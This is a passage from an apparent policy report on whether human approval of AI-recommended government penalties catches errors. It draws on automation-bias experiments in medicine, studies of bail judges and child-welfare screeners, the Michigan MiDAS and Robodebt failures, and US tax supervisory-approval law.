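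The suggestions were wrong much more often than a good commercial system's would be, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the radiologists were not using a real AI tool. The experiment also had no round without advice, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway.

Researchers in Beijing avoided both problems by testing a real system for detecting ruptured knee ligaments. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without it. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and they took about nine seconds per scan instead of 14. The AI's advice raised their accuracy from 88% to 99% when it was right, but lowered it from 77% to 67% when it was wrong. The researchers had shown them the AI's confidence in each diagnosis and warned them not to trust it when confidence was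 low, but wrong low-confidence advice still misled them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language model that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions on skin disease, then saw the model's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, and could change their own. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the model was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong. Some of the overall gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

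When physicians started with the right answer and the model disagreed, they kept their answer 92% of the time if they thought none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, but only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. These figures come from just 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations, so the citations' effect could be much smaller than this difference. The result is still worrying for penalty review because an AI-drafted finding will normally cite the agency's records. The factory's file could include a genuine printout showing no filings under its current facility number, which would seem to prove that 14 reports were missing.

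AI errors were rare in a fourth experiment, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists, or 2.3%. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 and agreed with the AI's wrong one in 93. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong when they worked without AI, and in the other 12 they had changed from right to wrong. Most of the uncorrected errors therefore came from cases that were hard for both the pathologists and the AI.

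The results correspond to two rates in the break-even formula. Accuracy when the advice is wrong is the catch rate, *d*, and accuracy when the advice is right is 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false-override rate.

| Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Accuracy when advice was right | Accuracy when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 30% | 81% | 25% |
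| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 30% | 82% | 46% |
| Knee MRI | 9% | 99% | 67% |
| Questions on skin disease | 13% | 90% | 34% |
| Lung pathology | 2% | 93% | 22% |

A catch rate of 40% is within this range, but a false-override rate of 1% looks optimistic, since only the knee experiment achieved it. The lung pathologists' rate was about 7%. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers wrongly override 7% of the correct ones, they add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every wrong recommendation. But the doctors had to give their own diagnosis, while an official can simply sign, so officials will probably override less often. That would reduce both the catch rate and the false-override rate.

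Training in AI does not seem to protect doctors from being misled by faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered advice and scored 84.9% on average. The other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. That average includes the three cases without planted errors, so the drop on the other three was probably larger. About 70% of the physicians chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

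Doctors still need help when the advice comes from a newer model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice. Doctors who saw the advice with warnings about its reliability scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw it without warnings.

People may not notice that advice has influenced them. After the knee experiment, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians. All 20 denied that the AI had misled them, although wrong advice had changed a right diagnosis 132 times across the whole group. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots often remembered seeing instrument readings that fitted their decision but had never appeared. A penalty reviewer could therefore sincerely believe they had checked the filings when they had not.

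### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Airport screeners look for weapons in thousands of bags that contain none. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become less willing to report what they see.

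Some of these misses were slips of the hand. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last response, the effect disappeared, but Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it returned with harder images. Errors in a penalty file are harder to see than a hammer in a suitcase, so reviewers may still miss them even with plenty of time to correct a slip.

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the luggage results suggest that reviewers would miss about 20% of the errors, nearly three times the miss rate when half of the images contained a tool. Officials reading files will have different miss rates, but they have the same reason to stop searching. At that error rate, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors has about a two-in-three chance of finding none in 20 files. After spending 200 hours on those files without finding an error, the reviewer may well spend less time on the next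 one.

The low-prevalence effect also means that experiments with many planted errors can overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the cases in one group contained errors, so doctors who noticed one had good reason to look for more. An official who sees one wrong recommendation in 20 has much less reason to do so.

When errors are rare, reviewers miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Suppose rarity reduces the illustrative agency's catch rate from 40% to 30%. If the false-override rate stays at 1%, the break-even penalty rises from about $95,000 to $182,000. If the false-override rate also falls, to 0.5%, the break-even penalty barely changes, at about $98,000. An agency that measured only the catch rate would think its reviewers had become much less useful.

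### Do people and AI do better together?

Human review improves accuracy only if the official and the AI system together do better than the system alone, because the system's recommendation would take effect without review. Doctors often do better with AI than without it, but that comparison doesn't show whether adding a human improves on the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. This loss was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in tasks where people made decisions rather than created something. Combining people and AI tended to improve the result when people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI alone was better. The experiments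 dated from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

Trials with language models have had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom had access to GPT-4. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access made little use of answers much better than their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials, one from 2026, in which AI improved physicians' performance but the combination was still not clearly better than AI alone.

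The knee experiment is an exception. The AI was right about 91% of the time and the clinicians about 87%, but together they reached 96%. In the lung experiment, the AI was right in nearly 98% of readings, but the pathologists who used it were right in only 91%. The likely reason for the difference is that the knee clinicians and their AI made mistakes on different cases. Without advice, the clinicians were right in 77% of the cases where the AI was wrong, while the pathologists were right in at most a third. Reviewers who struggle with the same cases the system gets wrong can't correct it very often, however hard they try.

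### When the AI is far more accurate than the person

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI models suggest diagnoses, order tests and debate the results, like a panel of doctors. 박 (2026) reported in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet search and 22% without them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

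The 47-point gap is too large to ignore, even though the comparison was somewhat unfair to doctors. In a real hospital, specialists or a team would handle the hardest cases. The comparison was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that it did not establish whether patients would do better.

Suppose a physician with textbooks reviewed the system's diagnoses of these hard cases, and the physician's mistakes were independent of the system's. The system would be right and the physician wrong in 0.83 × 0.64, or about 53%, of cases, and the reverse would be true in 0.17 × 0.36, or about 6%. A physician who overrode the system at every disagreement would therefore introduce nearly nine errors for each one corrected. Even a physician who knew exactly when to override could only raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. The possible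 gain is even smaller if the same cases are hard for both, as in the lung experiment.

This calculation applies to physicians who use their own judgement on the same evidence. A physician who knows that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples should override the system even if it is right 99% of the time. Likewise, an official who is worse than the AI at applying the penalty rules can still correct the factory's bill after finding three reports under an old facility number. As AI systems improve, disagreeing with a recommendation becomes a weak reason to override it, but knowing a fact that the system did not have remains as good a reason as before.

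### Do these results apply to penalties?

Medical experiments may overstate how readily penalty reviewers defer to automated advice. The knee clinicians spent seconds on each scan, whereas the illustrative reviewer has ten hours per file. Doctors in most experiments can use only the evidence in front of them, but an official can search other records or telephone the company. The company also has a strong incentive to point out mistakes, if it notices them. Experiments with civil servants and judges are closer to this work than any test with mammograms.

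In other ways, penalties are harder to review. A doctor may learn from surgery or a later test that a diagnosis was wrong, but an official who approves a wrong penalty may never learn of the mistake if the company pays without contesting it.

When officials have discretion over the amount, it can also be hard to tell whether the AI influenced them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. If an official chose $170,000 after seeing an AI recommendation of $175,000, there would be no simple way to tell whether the official had judged that amount independently or been anchored by the recommendation.

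## What officials have done with algorithmic recommendations

Officials have varied widely in how often they follow automated advice. Polish job counsellors changed fewer than one in a hundred of a system's decisions, while judges in Virginia ignored more than half of one kind of recommendation. Overrides improved decisions mainly when officials had relevant information that the system lacked, and frequent overrides did not always help.

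### Experiments with civil servants and other professionals

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, respectively.

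These experiments tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a person, so they can't rule out that people defer too much to both. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk-assessment tools, cites a 1975 study of judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If officials accept an inspector's proposed penalty as readily as a machine's, a rule that covers only AI recommendations doesn't address the similar risk from human ones.

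Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to act on a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may wear off. A penalty reviewer prone to selective adherence might check the filing records before approving a penalty against a well-known manufacturer but immediately approve one against a scrapyard. An agency that measured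 only its overall catch rate would not notice the difference.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether human oversight prevents discrimination, though with professionals from private industry. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided without AI. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who had advice which AI it came from.

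Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more money by always taking the advice. For this reason, the researchers describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

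The advice still changed the overall pattern of choices. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Reviewers who often disagree with a system can therefore still pass on its bias. If an AI recommended slightly higher penalties for foreign-owned companies, officials might change many of the amounts and still leave those companies paying more on average.

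### Call screeners who corrected faulty risk scores

Some of the best evidence that officials can catch a system's mistakes comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the screeners on its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored reported families from 1 to 20 on the risk that a child would later be placed outside the home or reported again. The screeners decided which reports to investigate, but if the placement score was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had used some wrong data, which made some scores too high or too low.

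De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have picked the right families, since social workers, after visiting them, opened a case for more than half of the underrated families, compared with 15% of the others.

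The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the families that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, which is close to the illustrative catch rate of 40%, but they also overrode about a third of all flags. With a false-override rate near a third, the review of penalties would do more harm than good. The comparison is a little unfair to the screeners, though, because the score covered only one of the things they had to consider, so declining to investigate a correctly flagged family was not necessarily a mistake.

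The screeners had information that the faulty scores did not reflect. They heard the caller describe what was happening to the child now, and they could open the county's records. Much of the trouble came from database queries that wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. The records still showed the correct history.

To be in the same position as the screeners, a reviewer in the factory's case would need to be able to search the agency's files for the three reports under the old number, not just see the system's summary.

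De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners had learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read the raw records. The tool also gave a score without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the records. The study used past decisions, so it could not test either idea. If the first is right, an agency's reviewers may get worse as staff who once worked out penalties themselves retire.

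A randomised trial in another American county provides stronger evidence that officials and an algorithm can do better together. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five child-protection workers who met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen part of the sample of 4,681, the teams could consult a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

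Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall with and without it. The teams did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that they had less work to do piecing together a family's history when they had the score, so they could focus more on the new allegation and what had changed at home.

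Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That result is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the algorithm did not decide cases alone for any group in the trial. Legal and practical constraints ruled that out.

### Judges who often reject the advice

Bail judges also have information that an algorithm lacks, but in one large city on the US east coast most of them used it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations for release and more than half of those for detention, or 18% overall.

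To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the judge had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This prevents a judge from looking worse merely for being more lenient. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the almost random assignment of similar defendants to stricter and more lenient judges.

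On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a count of overrides would not have identified them.

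The better and weaker judges seem to have relied on different extra facts. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a violent crime. If penalty reviewers varied in the same way, an agency with six reviewers would have about a 50% chance of having none whose overrides improved on the system's recommendations.

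*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge saw algorithmic risk recommendations in only some cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them less accurate. According to *Man and machine*, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and the judge's decisions matched the recommendations in about 70% of the cases where the judge saw them. Because the trial involved only one judge, it can't show how common it is for judges to be more accurate than the algorithms.

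Some overrides that look like mistakes serve a goal the algorithm wasn't designed to serve. Virginia began using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion. Judges were also lenient with young offenders who had high risk scores. Young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

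Penalty officials face the same kind of conflict if a system recommends the amount that would best deter violations and the law also requires them to consider fairness or ability to pay. An agency has to decide which of these goals count before it can judge whether an override was wrong.

Judges in Virginia seemed to use the scores less over time, whereas psychologists would expect their trust to grow. The recommendations still had some influence. Offenders who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

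Officials may follow a recommendation partly because it protects them from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and argues that they may work by changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on official advice is easier to defend if the person reoffends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues report that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A change in the judges' trust in the algorithm is unlikely to explain such a brief shift around an election.

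*Man and machine* concludes that the available studies do not suggest over-reliance by judges. That seems fair for risk scores, but reviewing penalties is a different kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion when people predict the future, where everyone makes mistakes, and automation bias when people diagnose something that has a right answer. A question such as how many reports a factory filed has a right answer, so bail studies may understate how readily a penalty reviewer would defer to an algorithm.

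A study of sentencing in Maryland is closer to penalty review, although it involved no AI. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) examined the effect of errors in about 10% of the worksheets used to calculate recommended sentences. The errors influenced the sentences judges gave for drug and violent offences. For violent offences, judges followed figures that were too low more readily than figures that were too high. The errors had no detectable effect for property offences, which judges see often. Judges seem to have paid less attention to the wrong figure when they already had a good idea of the right sentence.

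### Michigan's automated fraud penalties

Michigan went further than these courts and child-welfare agencies by letting software impose penalties. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. For almost two years, MiDAS could identify a suspect, make a finding of fraud and issue the penalty without any official examining the case.

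MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' quarterly wage reports, and could spread each quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits, although she told the truth.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. A claimant who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

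The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period and announced the results in August 2017. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. People had some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had found that 93% were wrong.

Human involvement seems to have helped, but the two error rates aren't enough to calculate what share of wrong findings the officials caught. Suppose the proposed findings were wrong 85% of the time, like the automated ones, and the officials never rejected a sound one. Out of every 100 findings, they would have had to reject 73 of the 85 wrong ones to reach an error rate of 44%. That is a catch rate of 86%, better than the doctors achieved in any of the experiments on wrong advice, but 12 of the 27 findings the officials approved would still have been wrong.

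The officials' real catch rate could have been much lower, because they may have received easier or sounder cases, such as those in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire. The category "some human participation" also doesn't distinguish an official who telephoned the employer from one who clicked a button.

The $100,000 threshold would have held very few of these penalties for approval. Michigan's ordinary unemployment benefits were at most $7,240 a year (20 weeks at $362 a week), so the penalty on a full year's benefits was at most $28,960. Longer federal benefits during the downturn could have raised the total, but most cases would have remained far below $100,000. A limit on the total value of a batch would have required approval early on, and an official who checked a small sample could have discovered the problem.

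Australia had a similar failure with Robodebt, a scheme in which the government demanded that people repay benefits. It didn't impose fines, although it added a 10% recovery fee in some cases. From 2015 to 2019, the government averaged people's annual income from tax records over two-week periods and treated the result as evidence that it had overpaid them. It wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people for about A$1.7 billion before conceding in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful.

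Before Robodebt, officials had often obtained wage details from employers. The scheme left recipients to find old payslips and disprove the debt. Merely adding an official's signature at the end would probably have made little difference, because the averaging was arithmetically correct and the official would have had no payslips to compare it with.

### Low override rates in Spain and Poland

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, and VioGén calculates a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman receives. The auditing organisation Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases. The rules allowed them to raise it but not lower it.

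Counsellors in Poland's job centres overrode their system even less often. From 2014, software used an interview and personal data to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. People in the third profile were eligible for very little. Counsellors could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the system the following year.

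| Setting | Share of recommendations overridden | Did the overrides help? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, diversion from prison | more than half | no detectable fall in reoffending |
| Allegheny County, families flagged for investigation | 34% | partly: more often when the flag was wrong |
| Bail trial with one judge | about 30% | the judge was more accurate than the algorithm alone |
| Bail in an east-coast city | 18% | no for 90% of judges, yes for 10% |
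| VioGén, Spain | about 5% | unknown |
| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | 0.58% | unknown |

The Polish counsellors overrode 0.58% of the profiles, but that rate alone is not enough to conclude that they simply followed the computer. The rate would be about the same if 0.58% of the profiles were wrong and the counsellors overrode exactly those, or if 30% were wrong and they caught one error in 50. Telling these cases apart requires checking how many of the unchanged decisions were right.

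The rules also affect the override rate. Spanish officers could not lower a risk level that was too high, so every such error counts as agreement. In Poland, counsellors recorded the interview answers themselves, so a counsellor who expected an unsuitable profile could have recorded a borderline answer differently, and the statistics would not show an override. Similarly, a penalty official who thought $140,000 was too much could change a factor score so that the system recommended $90,000.

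Other evidence does suggest that the Polish counsellors deferred too much. Panoptykon reported that they lacked time to consider the results, feared that changing them would cause trouble with their supervisors, and regarded the computer as objective. The first two reasons would discourage counsellors from changing a profile even when they were sure it was wrong.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

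In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend a human role in automated government decisions, most of which assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. After reviewing the research, Green concluded that people mostly can't do this reliably, and that explanations and training have not solved the problem.

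If that is right, the rules have a second fault. They let an agency justify a questionable tool by pointing to the official who has the final say, which reassures legislators and the public without making the tool any better. They also let the agency and the software company blame that official when a decision turns out badly, although the official had little chance of noticing the error.

The rule under study could have this effect. Its threshold adds another risk, because requiring approval above $100,000 seems to imply that AI may impose smaller penalties alone. Nearly all of Michigan's penalties were below that amount, so an agency could comply with the rule and still repeat most of what MiDAS did.

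Green proposes that before using the tool, the agency should have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. It would also have to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, if necessary by running experiments with the people who will oversee the tool. The agency could adopt the tool only if the public and its representatives reviewed this justification and approved it.

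The child-welfare studies are the best evidence against Green's pessimism about human abilities. Screeners in Allegheny County corrected faulty scores, and Grimon and Mills found that workers with a tool protected children better than workers without one. These results are still compatible with Green's proposal, because a county that has run a randomised trial has the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

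They do suggest that waiting for such evidence can do harm. Grimon and Mills note that some American states have held back from using algorithms in child welfare because of worries about bias. If the 21% fall in injury admissions would carry over to those states, some children there are suffering injuries that using an algorithm would have prevented. Delay is easier to accept with penalties, because the existing method usually continues in the meantime. But it still does harm if officials working alone make more mistakes than the system would.

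Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the European Union's AI Act that is unrelated to Grimon and Mills's trial, connects human oversight with several senses of fairness, including accountability and empathy. These purposes are reasons to involve an official who is no more accurate than the machine, but they don't support approval in name only. An official who hasn't considered the company's explanation has shown the company no empathy and can't give reasons for rejecting the explanation.

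It is also hard to prove that oversight rules legitimise bad tools, because that depends on what agencies would do without the rules. Michigan automated its fraud findings even without a human reviewer. If agencies will adopt such systems anyway, a weak review that catches some errors is better than none, as long as it doesn't introduce more errors than it corrects. Green's objection is strongest where the promise of review persuades a legislature to permit the tool.

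There is more agreement about testing. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, says that oversight can work and gives examples. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after being told how the algorithm worked. It proposes making tests of oversight compulsory, which would keep the human reviewer and adopt the most practical part of Green's proposal.

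Michigan could easily have tested its system before using it. At an error rate of 85%, an official who properly checked 20 findings would have expected to find 17 wrong. A system that is wrong 5% of the time is harder to test, because 20 findings contain only one error on average, and a reviewer who misses it may be careless or just unlucky.

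## What a signature proves: supervisor approval of US tax penalties

Since 1998, US law has required a supervisor to approve most federal tax penalties. This requirement resembles the rule under study, except that it applies to penalties of any size and human examiners propose most of them. Judges have had to decide what counts as approval, and auditors have checked whether supervisors gave it.

Under section 6751(b) of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not assess a penalty (record it as owed) unless the immediate supervisor of the official who proposed it has "personally approved (in writing)" the "initial determination of such assessment". A designated higher official can approve it instead. Congress exempted some routine penalties, such as those for filing or paying late.

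Congress wanted to stop examiners from threatening taxpayers with unjustified penalties, then offering to drop them if the taxpayers agreed to pay more tax. The Senate's report on the 1998 law said that the IRS should impose penalties only where appropriate and "not as a bargaining chip".

### When the supervisor has to approve

Approval can prevent such threats only if it comes early enough, and Congress set no clear deadline. It's hard to tell what the statute means by an "initial determination of such assessment", because an initial determination comes fairly early in a case and an assessment comes at the end. Jack Townsend, who writes about tax procedure, calls the provision "so textually screwed up that much of the statute is ambiguous" in Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Rejects Various Hail Mary Claim, Including APA Claims* (2025).

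In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court held that a supervisor must approve a penalty while still free to refuse it. That meant approving it no later than the day the IRS issued a notice of deficiency (the document that lets a taxpayer contest the tax in court before paying) or first raised the penalty in court. The court also called written approval "an element of a penalty claim" (quoted in Tax Notes), so the IRS must produce evidence of approval when it penalises an individual. A corporation must raise the lack of approval itself, and corporations would probably face most penalties above $100,000.

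The Tax Court set an earlier deadline. Under *Belair Woods* (2020), the supervisor normally had to approve before the IRS first formally told the taxpayer it had decided to seek the penalty. But The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written-supervisory-approval requirement for penalty* lists five appeals courts that accept approval at any time before assessment, as long as the supervisor can still refuse.

The Treasury chose the later deadline in December 2024. Under the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), a supervisor can approve as late as the day the IRS mails the notice of deficiency. If the taxpayer agrees to the penalty, the supervisor can approve it after the taxpayer has signed. The supervisor could still refuse, but the taxpayer would have negotiated without knowing whether anyone but the examiner supported the penalty.

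### Penalties that a computer proposes

Congress also exempted any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". Since at least 2002, the IRS has interpreted this to cover penalties assessed entirely by computer, according to *When Is A Penalty Automatically Calculated Through Electronic Means?*, a post on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing. The Tax Court agreed in *Craig S. Walquist et ux. v. Commissioner* (Lauber, 2019).

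The Walquists, a couple from Minnesota, reported $94,114 of income for 2014 and deducted $87,648 of it on the theory that US currency is not lawful money. IRS software matched their return against other records, found $1,215 in unreported unemployment benefits, and calculated that they owed $13,832 more in tax. Individuals owe a 20% penalty if they understate their tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater, so the software added a penalty of $2,766. It then sent the couple a letter proposing the tax and the penalty. They did not reply, and five weeks later it sent a notice of deficiency, though no IRS examiner had reviewed the penalty.

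Judge Albert Lauber held that the penalty needed no approval because the software had applied a fixed formula, and a penalty that no official had seen could hardly be used as a bargaining chip. But the software had apparently set the penalty about 13% too high, since the IRS reduced it to $2,444 after the couple went to court.

In another 2019 case, Tax Court judge Gustafson applied the exception to a company's penalty for filing its return late. Late-filing penalties require little judgement, but Procedurally Taxing asked whether software could ever "automatically calculate" negligence, which depends on how careful the taxpayer was. In *Piper Trucking* (2023), the Tax Court exempted a computer-generated penalty for intentional disregard of the duty to file wage statements, although finding intentional disregard takes at least as much judgement as finding negligence.

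Under the 2024 regulations, the exception depends on how the IRS proposes the penalty, however complicated the penalty is. A penalty is automatic if an IRS program generates the notice proposing it. It stops being automatic only if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the penalty goes any further.

In an IRS example, the agency's Automated Underreporter, a program that compares tax returns with information from third parties, finds a discrepancy and sends the taxpayer a notice proposing more tax and a penalty. The taxpayer has 30 days to respond, but writes only to ask for more time. The IRS grants the extra time and receives nothing further, so the computer issues a notice of deficiency. No supervisor has to approve the penalty, because the taxpayer never disputed it.

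One commenter on the draft regulations pointed out that the IRS could ignore a taxpayer's objection and still claim the exemption, since no employee would have considered the objection. The Treasury replied that IRS policy already calls for full and fair consideration of a taxpayer's evidence. It added that if no employee had proposed the penalty, there would be no supervisor to approve it.

The exemption saves supervisors from reviewing penalties that nobody disputes. But it also relies on people who receive a wrong penalty to notice and object, which failed badly with Michigan's fraud questionnaires.

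### What the exception could mean for AI

No court seems to have decided whether the exception covers a penalty proposed by a modern AI system, but the wording of the regulations suggests that it does. An AI model is a computer program, so if it generated the notice by itself, the penalty would need no approval, even if deciding on it took a great deal of judgement. The exception has no dollar limit. At a 20% rate, a $500,000 understatement of tax leads to a $100,000 penalty, and no official would have to see it unless the taxpayer objected.

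Lauber's reasoning in *Walquist* supports a narrower reading, because it relied on the penalty following from a formula. A language model that judges whether a company took reasonable care does not apply a formula, and may recommend different sums for the same file. A taxpayer could argue that such a penalty is not "calculated", although *Piper Trucking* makes this argument harder. Lauber's point about bargaining would also fail if an AI system could negotiate, since it could offer to drop a penalty in return for a quick settlement.

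If an examiner reads the AI's draft and then proposes the penalty, the ordinary rule probably applies and a supervisor has to approve it. The IRS could therefore avoid supervisor approval by taking the examiner out of the process. The rule under study works the opposite way and requires approval when a machine has made the recommendation.

### Four signatures on a $45.6 million penalty

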